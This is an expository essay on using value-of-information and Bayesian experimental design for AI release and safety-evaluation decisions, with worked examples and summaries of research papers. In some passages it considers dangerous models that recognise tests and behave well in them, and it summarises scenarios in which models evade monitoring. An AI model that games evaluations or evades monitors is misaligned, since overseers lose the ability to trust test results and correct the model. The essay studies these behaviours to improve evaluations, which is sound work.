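The recordings in the epilepsy test also came from the simulator, not from patients. Gorecki and colleagues caution that if real observations differ from the simulated ones, either approach may recommend a poor action, and its performance on simulated data may no longer reliably predict its performance on real data.

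## What one more run is worth

The *value of information* of a run is the expected utility of the best choice after seeing its result, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) credits Howard with the groundwork for this idea, and Raiffa and Schlaifer with applying it to the choice of the best of several options. With *r* for a possible run, *z* for its result and *x* for the data so far,

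V(r) = Σ_z p(z | x, r) · max_a EU(a | x, z) − max_a EU(a | x)

Without the run, the decision-maker takes the action that is best now, which gives the last term. With the run, they see the result *z*, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and take the action that is best given *z*. Since they do not know *z* in advance, the sum averages over the possible results.

The value is never negative for someone who uses the result properly. They could always ignore the result and keep their original action, and that action's expected utility, averaged over all possible results, equals its expected utility now. If the original action stays best whatever the result, the value is zero, however much they learn from the run.

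### One release decision

Suppose the prior chance that a model is dangerous is 10%. Releasing it yields +10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, and holding it back yields 0. Releasing it untested has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the developer should hold it back. An available test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Result | Probability of the result | Chance of danger | Expected utility of release | Best choice |
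|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 10% | −11 | Hold back |
| Pass | 0.83 | 2.4% | 4.9 | Release |
| Flag | 0.17 | 47% | −89 | Hold back |

The developer gains only if the model passes, so the test is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4.1. A perfect test would allow the release of every safe model and no dangerous one, so it would be worth 9, the most that any test of this model can be worth.

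Two such tests are worth 6.49 together if their errors are independent. If a dangerous model can recognise both tests and behave well in them, the second adds much less. The developer should release the model only if it passes both. If the first test flags the model, a pass on the second would still leave a 16% chance of danger, so the second test cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. If the model passes the first test, the second raises the expected utility from 4.94 to 7.82. The developer should therefore run the second test only if the model passes the first and the second costs less than about 2.9.

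At a price of 1 per test, running both tests at once gives a net expected utility of 6.49 − 2 = 4.49. Running the second only after a pass gives 4.66, because the developer pays for it only 83% of the time. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, distinguish plans like the first, which fix the set of observations in advance, from *conditional plans*, in which each choice depends on the results so far. If only the price of the tests counts, a conditional plan never has a lower expected utility, but it takes longer.

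The value of the test also depends on the prior chance of danger. Below about 0.6%, the developer would release the model even after a flag, and above about 18%, they would hold it back even after a pass, so the test is worthless in both cases. Its value peaks at 6.7 when the prior is 4.8%, the point at which releasing and holding back have the same expected utility. At a prior of 20%, a pass would lower the chance of danger to 5.3%, which is still too high for release.

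At that prior, a developer who released the model after any pass would do worse with the test than without it. The expected utility would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = −0.8, compared with 0 for holding every model back. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, gives a similar example from driving. A driver sees a truck brake in the next lane and changes lanes without considering that the truck may have braked for a hidden car. Under Xu's numbers, this driver does slightly worse than one who never looked at the truck.

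### When nobody can act on the result

The same reasoning applies to an entire evaluation programme. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that evaluates an AI agent it has already deployed and can pay engineers to repair it. If the firm cannot make repairs, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, the evaluation has no value before costs, and the firm loses whatever it spends on it. Likewise, a safety evaluation would have no value before costs for a release whose date and safeguards the developer had already settled. Its results might still be useful to regulators or for the next model, but their value for those decisions is calculated separately.

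Zhang and Esposito also find that being able to make more repairs does not always make evaluation more valuable. Engineers who can fix only one of two faults benefit from knowing which is worse, but if they can fix both for free, they will do so whatever the evaluation finds. When repairs cost money, the findings still help engineers decide which repairs are worth making.

Better information can be worth far more than better use of existing information. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) studies how to assign language models to 150 management tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance software work. Assigning models by the available estimates of their success cost $70,625 in total, including losses from failed tasks. This was only about $1,000 less than using the best single model for every task. Fuller information about the models' quality would have saved roughly another $35,000.

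### Three aims in choosing data

Most methods for choosing experiments aim to reduce uncertainty in general rather than to improve the final decision. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty, and is zero for a certainty and one bit for a fair coin toss. The *expected information gain* of a run is the average amount by which it reduces entropy. In the release example, the test is worth 4.1 at a prior of 10%, where its expected information gain is 0.16 bits. At a prior of 20%, the test is worth nothing, even though its expected information gain rises to 0.28 bits.

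A narrower aim is to find out which action is best. Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues developed a method for this (*Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, 2024), with a doctor's choice of treatment as the main example. A Gaussian process for each treatment predicts its outcome for the patient. Random draws from these Gaussian processes give the probability that each treatment is the best, and the method calculates the entropy of those probabilities. For each past patient whose outcome the doctor could look up, it simulates possible outcomes, refits the Gaussian process to each one and recalculates the entropy. The doctor then looks up the outcome of the past patient whose simulated outcomes gave the lowest average entropy.

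Filstroff and colleagues tested this on simulated data with four possible decisions, on a partly simulated medical dataset with three, and on the records of 606 patients with suspected knee osteoarthritis, where the decision was when to schedule the next follow-up, with five options. Each experiment added ten outcomes one at a time and repeated this over 200 random splits of the data. The targeted method led to the correct decision most often on all three datasets. In the knee data, the alternatives barely improved the decisions, including a method designed to predict the patient's own outcomes as precisely as possible.

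Certainty about the best action can still be a poor guide to what a run is worth. In the release example, the best action depends only on whether the model is dangerous, so the test would also score 0.28 bits under this method at a prior of 20%. The score doesn't reflect the size of the stakes. Suppose a developer is choosing between two safeguards, each equally likely to be better, and the better one is worth 0.1 more. Finding out which is better provides one bit of information about the best action but is worth only 0.05. Finding out whether the model in the release example is dangerous provides 0.47 bits and is worth 9. Filstroff and colleagues acknowledge that their method can use its budget to separate two treatments that work almost equally well. When a good treatment is enough, they suggest targeting the highest achievable utility instead.

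The remaining aim is to lower the expected loss of the final decision, which is the same as maximising the value of information. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) measured the effect of collecting data for the wrong loss. In one experiment, they fitted a Gaussian process to a curve using three starting points and 25 chosen ones. They scored its predictions by ordinary squared error and by a weighted version in which errors count much more where the curve is high.

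| How the method chose the points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each targeted method did best on the loss it targeted. The method that targeted weighted error had a worse squared error than choosing points at random, because it neglected the low parts of the curve. Similarly, an evaluator who chooses runs to get an accurate average score could learn little about the few tasks that determine whether a release is safe.

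Calculating the expected loss normally requires finding the best action separately for every possible result. Huang and colleagues show that a formula can replace this search for a broad family of losses, including squared error and logarithmic loss, for which the best action is an average, possibly a weighted one. The choice between releasing and holding back a model falls outside this family, but the search is trivial because there are only two actions to compare. The main difficulty for an evaluator is the number of possible test results.

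### Action-BED

Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, avoid the separate searches by training one neural network to choose the runs and another to choose the final action. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing experiments. Let *π* be a testing policy, which chooses each run in the light of earlier results, and *h* the full history of runs and results. Let ℓ(a, θ) be the loss from taking action *a* when the facts are *θ*. The *expected future loss* of the policy is

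EFL(π) = E_h [ min_a E_θ|h [ ℓ(a, θ) ] ]

The inner part is the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can achieve after seeing *h*, and the outer average is over all the histories the policy might produce. If the loss is negative utility, the whole policy's value of information is the lowest expected loss without any tests minus EFL(π).

Computing this directly requires a posterior and a search for the best action for every simulated history. Rossa and colleagues instead search over *action policies*. An action policy *α* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and the expected future loss becomes

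EFL(π) = min_α E_θ,h [ ℓ(α(h), θ) ]

The two expressions are equal because a policy can choose a separate action for each history, so the best policy takes the best action for each one. The average now runs over facts and histories together, so simulated pairs of the two can replace the posterior, as in Alsing and colleagues' method.

The release example has only four possible action policies for one test:

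| Action policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always hold back | 0 |
| Always release | −11 |
| Release only after a pass | 4.1 |
| Release only after a flag | −15.1 |

The best of them gives 4.1, the same answer as before, without the posterior probabilities of 2.4% and 47%. Twenty tests with two results each would have more than a million possible histories, far too many for a list of policies, which is why the method uses neural networks. Training repeats four steps:

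1. Draw a set of facts from the prior.
2. Simulate the whole experiment, with the design network choosing each run from the results so far.
3. Give the history to the action network and compute the loss of the action it chooses.
4. Adjust both networks in the direction that reduces the average loss.

The fourth step normally requires a differentiable simulator and loss, so that the computer can work out how a small change in either network would alter the loss. If the simulator is not differentiable, a noisier method is available, but it requires the derivatives of the log-likelihood. A program with an intractable likelihood and abrupt jumps in its output may satisfy neither requirement.

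Rossa and colleagues also prove an *equivalence theorem*. Under mild conditions, minimising the expected loss of a decision is the same as minimising the expected uncertainty after the experiment, for a suitable measure of uncertainty. Given a loss, they score a set of probabilities by the loss from taking the action that is best under them. Nobody can improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe, because a different report can only lead to an equally good or worse action. Conversely, one can treat reporting a probability distribution as an action. Entropy then corresponds to a logarithmic loss on the reported probabilities, and variance to squared error.

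For the release decision, we can count a loss of 200 for releasing a dangerous model, 10 for holding back a safe one, and 0 otherwise. The matching measure of uncertainty, for a probability of danger *p*, is

h(p) = min(200p, 10(1 − p))

This uncertainty is 9 before the test, 4.8 after a pass and 5.3 after a flag. It averages 4.9 after the test, so the test reduces it by 4.1, which is again the test's value. The theorem means that Action-BED uses an existing standard for a good experiment. Lindley and Dawid had already described similar standards for single experiments. Action-BED's advance is computational, because its new form of the standard is easier to optimise.

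### What Action-BED achieved

Rossa and colleagues compared Action-BED with methods that maximise information gain. *Deep Adaptive Design* trains a network to choose experiments, and ALINE trains one network to both choose experiments and approximate the posterior. After training each competing method's design network, they trained a separate action network for it on the same loss. The tasks were to locate two hidden signal sources from 30 measurements, to estimate the physical properties of a single and a double pendulum by pushing them, and to recognise a handwritten digit from five small patches.

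| Task and measure | Action-BED | Deep Adaptive Design | ALINE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources, squared error | 0.0055 | 0.056 | 0.0021 | 0.224 |
| Single pendulum, squared error | 0.0060 | 0.0072 | 0.0235 | 0.0290 |
| Double pendulum, squared error | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.00112 | 0.00200 |
| Digits, accuracy on new images | 97.4% | 81.8% | 91.6% | 71.4% |

ALINE located the sources with lower squared error than Action-BED, though it took about 2.5 times as long to train. Rossa and colleagues suggest that ALINE benefited from a reward after every measurement, while Action-BED learns only from the final loss. When trained with a different loss that rewards very precise estimates, Action-BED did better than ALINE, and its measurements provided more information. But this version occasionally made large mistakes, which gave it a higher squared error than the version trained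 on squared error. An evaluator worried about rare disasters would need a loss that penalises large mistakes heavily.

More information does not always lead to a better decision. On the single pendulum, Deep Adaptive Design gained slightly more information than the version of Action-BED trained on squared error, but its error was 20% higher. In the digit task, Deep Adaptive Design had to target information about the whole image because it requires an explicit likelihood, and none was available for the digit. A variant without this requirement targeted information about the digit itself and reached 95.1% accuracy. Most of Action-BED's improvement over Deep Adaptive Design on this task therefore seems to come from targeting the digit rather than the whole image, and a smaller part from training directly on the classification loss.

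The main results come from one training run per method, although repeated runs on two of the tasks gave similar rankings. Performance fell substantially when Rossa and colleagues paired the design network from one training run with the action network from another, so an evaluator could not safely replace the testing policy and keep the old decision rule.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) had already used one network both to choose experiments and to make the final decision. It scored each experiment by its *decision utility gain*, the improvement in the expected utility of the best decision. According to Rossa and colleagues, that method approximates the distribution of future outcomes and still searches explicitly for the best action, while Action-BED does neither. They provide their code in a software library described in *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and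 colleagues, 2026), which also reports a large comparison of methods for experimental design.

Alsing and colleagues tried to limit the number of simulations, but Action-BED uses them freely to get more from a fixed number of real experiments. Training took between 9 minutes and about 20 hours on a graphics processor. For an evaluator, the real experiments would be evaluation runs, and the simulator would be a fast statistical model of how safe and dangerous models perform in them. The method could then plan an entire evaluation before the first run, but the plan would be only as good as that statistical model.

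### Runs with different prices

The simplest way to account for a run's cost is to express it in the same units as utility and subtract it from the run's value. Dividing the value by the cost instead can lead to a different choice. Suppose the developer in the release example can buy the original test for 0.5, or a more thorough one for 3 that catches 95% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. Each can be run only once. The thorough test is worth 7.55, or 4.55 after its cost, and the original test is worth 4.1, or 3.6 after its cost. But per unit of cost, the original test is worth 8.2 and the thorough one 2.5. A developer who can run only one of them should choose the thorough test if they can afford 3.

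A test's value also depends on when it is run. If the model has already passed the thorough test, the cheap test is worth nothing, because the developer would release the model even if the cheap test flagged it. If the cheap test comes first and the model passes, the thorough test is still worth 4.1, which is more than it costs. The full plan yields 4.5 after costs, almost the same as the thorough test alone.

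Evaluators often have no such numbers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes roughly comparing an evaluation's informational value with its burden on the developer, taking into account the developer's size and the model's estimated risk. If the burden is clearly out of proportion to the value, a less burdensome evaluation may be more appropriate. According to the paper, a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is also unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so a simple test can sometimes make a more expensive one unnecessary.

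There is an exact solution for a problem known as *Pandora's box*, which Weitzman solved in 1979. Each of several closed boxes contains a prize of unknown value and has its own opening cost. The player can open any number of boxes and then keeps the best prize. This resembles an evaluator's search for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's strongest performance. Each box has an index *g*, the value at which the expected improvement exactly covers the cost *c*:

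E[max(prize − g, 0)] = c

The player opens the box with the highest index first and stops when the best prize so far is at least as large as every remaining index. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) explains that this policy maximizes expected utility if the boxes are independent.

For example, box A costs 1 to open and contains 10 with probability 0.5, and box B costs 2 and contains 40 with probability 0.1. Otherwise, the boxes are empty. Box A has the higher expected gain after costs, 4 compared with 2, and the higher gain per unit of cost. But box B has the higher index, 20 compared with 8. Opening B first yields 5.6 on average, compared with 5.5 for opening A first, because a player who finds the 40 in B has no reason to pay for A, while one who finds the 10 in A should still open B.

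AI test results are rarely independent, since a model that does well on one prompt usually does well on similar ones. The 2024 paper's method therefore recalculates the indices after every run using a Gaussian process. This usually works well, but the proof of optimality no longer applies. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) uses a related index to choose between combinations of language model, prompt and settings. On four standard question sets, its method often found a near-best combination at a small fraction of the cost of testing them all.

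### Looking several steps ahead

The value of a single run can be misleading when more runs could follow. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call an analysis *myopic* if the analyst assumes only one more test will follow. Analysts assume this because considering every possible sequence of tests usually takes too much computation.

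In the release example, one more test after a flag is worth nothing. Two more are worth 0.52, because passing both would reduce the chance of danger to 4.2%, just low enough for release. The developer would run the second test only if the model passed the first, so this plan is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.33. A myopic developer would stop after the first flag even if the tests were almost free.

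The value of information does not always have diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin's intuitive explanation is that several observations may be necessary before anyone changes their mind. If returns always diminished, choosing the best single observation at each step would guarantee about 63% of the highest possible value, but that guarantee does not hold without diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin also prove that finding the best set of observations is extremely hard in general, even for some fairly simple statistical models.

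The problem is worse for noisy tests. Suppose a test catches only 60% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones. At a prior of 10%, one test is worth nothing, because the developer would hold the model back even after a pass. Two independent tests are worth 1.21, three are worth 1.81 and four are worth 2.28. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes this S-shaped curve and compares a single noisy experiment to judging a baseball player by one turn at bat. It suggests calculating the value of a block of repeats as if the block were a single, more precise experiment, an approach that suits noisy agent tests.

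Radner and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist!* (2024) disputes how general this pattern is. It shows that, with a natural measure of the amount of information, returns diminish and the first amount has a positive value, provided the decision-maker gets the most useful information of any given amount. If the decision-maker instead gets the least useful information of that amount, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. Evaluators mostly have to choose from the tests that exist, so they cannot count on getting the most useful information.

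### When no further run is worth its price

A full plan compares stopping now with every possible continuation. Let W(x) be the highest expected utility, after future costs, that the decision-maker can achieve from data *x*, and let c(r) be the cost of run *r*. Then

W(x) = max { max_a EU(a | x), max_r [ −c(r) + Σ_z p(z | x, r) · W(x, z) ] }

The decision-maker can either stop and take the best action now, or pay for another run and continue optimally based on its result. They should stop when no continuation has a higher expected utility than the best action now. A myopic rule replaces W(x, z) with the utility of stopping right after the next run, so it can stop too early.

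Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, propose a rule of this simpler kind, which stops the search when no untried input has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that, with either of two matching acquisition functions, the expected sum of the search costs and the shortfall from the best input is no higher than if the search had stopped after its first run. This protects against wasteful searching but does not guarantee a result close to the best possible. If the costs are unknown, the user can fit another Gaussian process to the logarithms of past costs and use the expected cost instead.

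In tests of tuning machine-learning models, the rule was among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 datasets, depending on the acquisition function and the price of computing time. In another test, simpler rules did better on two of three image datasets. Xie and colleagues also kept the rule from stopping during the first 20 evaluations, because the surrogate's early estimates were unstable. A budget of 20 long agent runs would end before the rule could take effect. Their method treats each result as exact, and they leave noisy evaluations to future work.

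The user also has to decide how to convert costs into utility. In Xie and colleagues' example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds for a one-point gain in accuracy values each second at 0.00001, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. A release decision requires putting the harm from a dangerous model, the benefit of a safe one, and the cost of testing on the same scale. If one unit of utility in the release example is worth $1 million, the first test is worth $4.1 million, and the cost of a $40,000 evaluation is negligible. But if the benefit of 10 builds up evenly over a year, delaying a safe model by a week loses about $190,000. The time a test takes could then matter more than the price of its runs in deciding whether to stop testing.

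## What an evaluation run simulates and what it leaves out

The argument for carrying these methods over to safety evaluation has four premises:

1. An evaluation run acts like a call to a simulator.
2. Someone can assign utilities to the consequences of releasing a model.
3. A surrogate fitted to past runs can predict the results of runs that nobody has made.
4. An evaluator who saves runs in this way still reaches a sound decision.

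If all four premises hold, evaluators could decide on a release with a fraction of today's runs. Premises 1 and 2 are about what the quantities in the decision formula mean, so we can examine them before fitting any surrogate.

### The decision formula for a frontier model

The deer cull and a release decision fill in the formula as follows:

| Part of the formula | Deer cull | Release decision |
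|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts, θ | Four rates in the population model | What the AI model can and tends to do, and how strong attackers and defenders are |
| Data, x | Weekly counts of deer and wolves | Test results |
| Action, a | Number of hunters and length of the cull | Release, restrict or delay |
| Outcome, y | Deer population over the next year | Benefits, attacks and accidents after release |
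| Utility, u | Minus the cost of hunters and lost crops | Value of the benefits minus the harm |
| Prior for θ | Plausible rates before the counts | Beliefs before testing, perhaps from earlier models |
| Likelihood of x | Chance of these counts at given rates | Chance of these results at a given level of ability |
| Probability of y | Population model with hunting | A model of harm |

Alsing and colleagues treat their simulator as a black box that takes the facts and an action, and returns the data, the outcome and its utility. An evaluation run takes a task and returns only one piece of the data, so it is closer to counting deer than to simulating them. The evaluator cannot choose the facts. The mayor's program can show what the counts would look like if wolves bred twice as fast, but nobody can run a frontier model with its hacking skill doubled. Testing an older, weaker model helps a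 little, although its skill is also known only from tests. The run also returns no outcome, because nothing that happens in a test environment is a consequence of release.

Some tests imitate an outcome more closely. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes long scenarios in which a model can pursue harmful goals and evade monitoring inside a contained simulation. It also divides loss of control into motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and measures 13 aspects of these with cheaper tests. The combined score from the cheaper tests correlated at 0.84 with the failure rates in the long scenarios, so it accounts for about 71% of their variation. This is encouraging for replacing long runs with short ones, but both measures come from tests. A contained simulation has no real users, defenders or bystanders, and we cannot infer from its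 failure rate how often the same failure would occur after release or how much damage it would do.

### From a test score to a ransom

To get from test results to harm, an evaluator needs a model of what people would do with the AI system. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for cyberattacks. In one of them, groups of about ten skilled criminals break into small firms through flaws in public-facing software. They steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the annual damage without AI:

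1. *Groups.* They start from about 700 gangs that rent ransomware from its makers, and assume that 200 are of this size and skill. Of those, 40% attack firms of the right size, 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of what is left get in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 groups.
2. *Attempts.* A group's working hours would allow about 150 attempts a year, past successes suggest 350, and the steady income that a group needs suggests 400. Murray and colleagues settle on 200.
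3. *Success.* An attack must succeed at nine uncertain steps, such as gaining access, running code and spreading through the network. The estimated chances are 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 6.4%.
4. *Damage.* Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. A ransom averages $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, which adds $165,000.

The total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

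Test scores enter the chain through expert judgement. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. For each factor, they described the hardest task that an AI model could solve and asked for the factor's value if attackers had that model. Nine human experts answered for the ransomware scenario. Because this takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its most likely values were:

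| Factor | Without AI | Best scores as of October 2025 | Every task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

They then drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' estimates. The most likely annual loss was $103 million at the October 2025 scores and $196 million for an AI that solves every task. We cannot compare these figures with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and these figures are the peaks of very lopsided distributions.

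At the October 2025 scores, the 90% range for the annual loss runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of almost 200. Raising those scores to perfect less than doubles the most likely loss. Measuring the score exactly would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty about harm. A method that measured it with a tenth of the runs would save money but leave most of that uncertainty in place.

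The true uncertainty is probably even larger. The human experts expected much greater increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as great. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a score on either test with a change in any factor. Neither test fit ransom negotiations well, and they chose Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer the method as a starting point that other experts can correct.

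The chain also leaves out the developer's choice of how to release the model. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the model, so their estimate is the same whether the developer releases it freely or behind strong safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If free release added $90 million a year in damage and safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, a restricted release would add $9 million. Testers can help measure that factor by trying to get past the safeguards during evaluation runs. The published baseline is a world without useful AI, but a developer would also need to compare release with a world in which attackers can already use competitors' models.

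*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, stresses that a capability test score does not measure risk. It describes a different approach, closer to what a run can measure. Researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. An evaluator could concentrate runs on such steps, but someone would still have to estimate how many more attacks that reduction would cause.

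Cybercrime is also easier to model than other harms, because criminals attack often enough to leave records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same kind of harm model to biological weapons and finds too little evidence to support a numerical limit. For loss of control, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes the lack of relevant historical data. The harm model is therefore weakest for the outcomes that would matter most in a release decision.

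### Two meanings of an intractable likelihood

Alsing and colleagues' method is designed for intractable likelihoods, a term that applies only to data that some program can produce. Nobody knows the probability of harm after an AI model's release, and simulation cannot help because no trustworthy program produces the outcomes. If an evaluator supplied Murray and colleagues' chain, the method would find the best action according to that chain. If the chain were wrong by a factor of ten, the method would still reach the wrong answer, though with fewer runs.

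Language models are unusual because the probability of any particular reply is easy to compute. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so

p(reply | prompt) = Π_t p(token_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

Anyone can do this calculation with an open model, one whose parameters are public, but for a closed model the developer has to reveal the token probabilities.

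The result is of little use by itself. If each token in a 100-token reply has a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An evaluator wants the probability of getting any harmful reply:

P(harm | prompt) = Σ_{harmful replies} p(reply | prompt)

If harmful replies had a combined probability of 1% and each had the probability just given, there would be more than 10²⁸ of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token replies to check, and something has to judge which are harmful. Evaluators therefore sample replies and count the harmful ones, which becomes expensive when harmful replies are very rare. In an agent task, the outcome also depends on replies from websites and other programs, and the probabilities of those replies can't be computed from the model's parameters.

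For test scores, the likelihood often has a simple formula. Suppose a model has the same chance θ of solving each of 40 tasks, independently, and it solves 12. The likelihood is

p(12 solved | θ) = C(40, 12) · θ¹² · (1 − θ)²⁸

where C(40, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 tasks from 40. Real tasks differ in difficulty, but a formula can allow for that too.

There are also formulas for tests of dangerous capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, arrange dangers on a single scale of severity. Let *D* be the highest level the model can actually reach, *d* a lower level that evaluators want to detect, and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. Then

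P(tests reveal level d or higher) = 1 − exp(−∫_d^D r(u) du)

If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level and the model's true level is two above *d*, the tests have a 63% chance of detecting that the model is above *d*. Doubling the sensitivity raises the chance to 86%. The formula assumes that tests can underestimate a model's danger but not overestimate it, because the model fails any test above its true level. It gives the probability of the test results for each possible level of danger, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule.

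Evaluators who work with scores therefore seldom need special methods for intractable likelihoods, but they do need a model of harm. Bova and colleagues deliberately omit one, explaining that limits on risk, as opposed to capability, would require data on the harm that follows a release, and that such data were lacking in 2024.

### Few ways to release a model and many ways to test it

Much of the saving in the deer cull came from searching efficiently through combinations of hunters and months. A developer choosing between release, restriction and delay has only three expected utilities to compare, so there is no large space to search. Given a model of harm, a program could estimate each utility separately and pick the highest. It might use an acquisition function to divide the simulations among the three actions.

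The developer could add more options to the list, for example by varying how many users get access or when they get it. Choosing among these options would require a model of harm that distinguishes between 10,000 users and 20,000. Harm estimates for a single scenario range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so small differences between release plans would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

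The choice of tests offers far more combinations. An evaluator with 12 candidate tests can choose 4,096 different sets, before deciding on prompts, tools and the number of attempts. For safeguards, a developer might set how strictly a filter blocks dangerous requests, how many requests a user may make, and how suspicious an account must look before a person reviews it. Six such controls with five settings each give 15,625 combinations.

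An evaluation run on a safeguard acts largely like a simulator call. The evaluator sets the controls, runs a batch of attacks and ordinary requests, and records how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary requests the filter blocks. The evaluator can choose any setting, each result is expensive and noisy, and similar settings probably give similar results, so this is a standard problem for Bayesian optimisation. The same applies to searching for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's strongest performance.

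Such a search finds the best setting against the attacks in the test. Real attackers can try others, and a safeguard that blocks 99% of the test attacks may do worse against people who have months to look for a way around it. The search also needs a score that combines successful attacks with blocked ordinary requests, so the developer has to decide how many blocked ordinary requests should count as much as one successful attack.

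### Whose losses count

Companies already make launch decisions by this kind of calculation. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, describe how Amazon can decide whether to launch a new supply chain policy or go back to the old one after an experiment. The policy may raise revenue but require more investment, or improve profits but annoy customers. The people responsible assign a weight λ to each measure. If τ is the expected effect on a measure after the experiment, and launching and going back have direct costs of c₁ and c₀, the expected losses are

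loss from launching = −Σ_j λ_j τ_j + c₁

loss from going back = Σ_j λ_j τ_j + c₀

and the company chooses the smaller. Ng and Imbens obtain the prior for the effects from the results of earlier experiments. In more than 70 real experiments, this prior raised the share of effects that counted as statistically significant by 38%.

A developer could draw on earlier releases in the same way, but it would have far fewer of them, and none would have caused a catastrophe. Amazon also gains or loses most of the money in its example, so it has good reason to choose sensible weights, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company.

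In the release example, where the chance of danger is 10%, suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss of 200. Releasing the model untested is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to the developer. The test raises this to 7.7, so the developer would pay at most 0.7 for it, compared with 4.1 if it bore the full loss. If the test costs 2, the developer will skip it, even though it is worth about twice that to everyone together.

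Ng and Imbens note that a company can protect an important measure by giving it a very large weight, which acts as a guardrail. In a linear formula, the large weight also magnifies improvements, so a small and uncertain gain on the protected measure can justify serious declines in other measures. A developer who wants to prevent harm without rewarding apparent gains in safety needs a loss that applies only when safety gets worse.

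An extreme loss can also settle the decision before any test. In the release example, releasing the model untested is worthwhile if a dangerous release loses less than 90. After a pass, release is worthwhile if that loss is less than 405. A developer who puts the loss above 405 will hold the model back whatever this test shows, so the test has no value to them.

If the loss is set at a million to represent a catastrophe, release is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is below about 1 in 100,000. Seven passes in a row would achieve this if the tests' errors were independent. But if 1% of dangerous models recognise every test and pass them all, the probability of danger after seven passes is still about 0.23%, more than 200 times too high. At such stakes, the release decision depends almost entirely on the chosen loss and on a guess about the share of dangerous models that can fool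 every test, and more runs of the same kind would not change either of these.

### Thresholds and limits on harm

Developers mostly avoid these calculations. According to Murray and colleagues, developers at the end of 2025 usually followed if-then rules, adding certain safeguards if test results showed a certain level of a dangerous capability. A *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe to deploy, does not require utilities either, and Bova and colleagues class it as a qualitative approach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the limits frontier companies have proposed and looks for a common number, or a procedure for deriving one. For misuse, it recommends limits on expected harm, calculated with an explicit model of how the harm would occur.

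If-then rules have practical advantages. A developer can publish a rule before testing starts, outsiders can check whether a score has crossed the threshold, and nobody has to assign a monetary value to a death. But Murray and colleagues object that a rule based on capability does not measure risk, so it cannot be used to judge how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Such a rule also treats each capability separately, even though an attacker may need several together.

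A threshold does not remove the value judgement. If a safe release gains *B* and a dangerous one loses *L*, releasing is better than holding back when the probability of danger *p* satisfies

p < B / (B + L)

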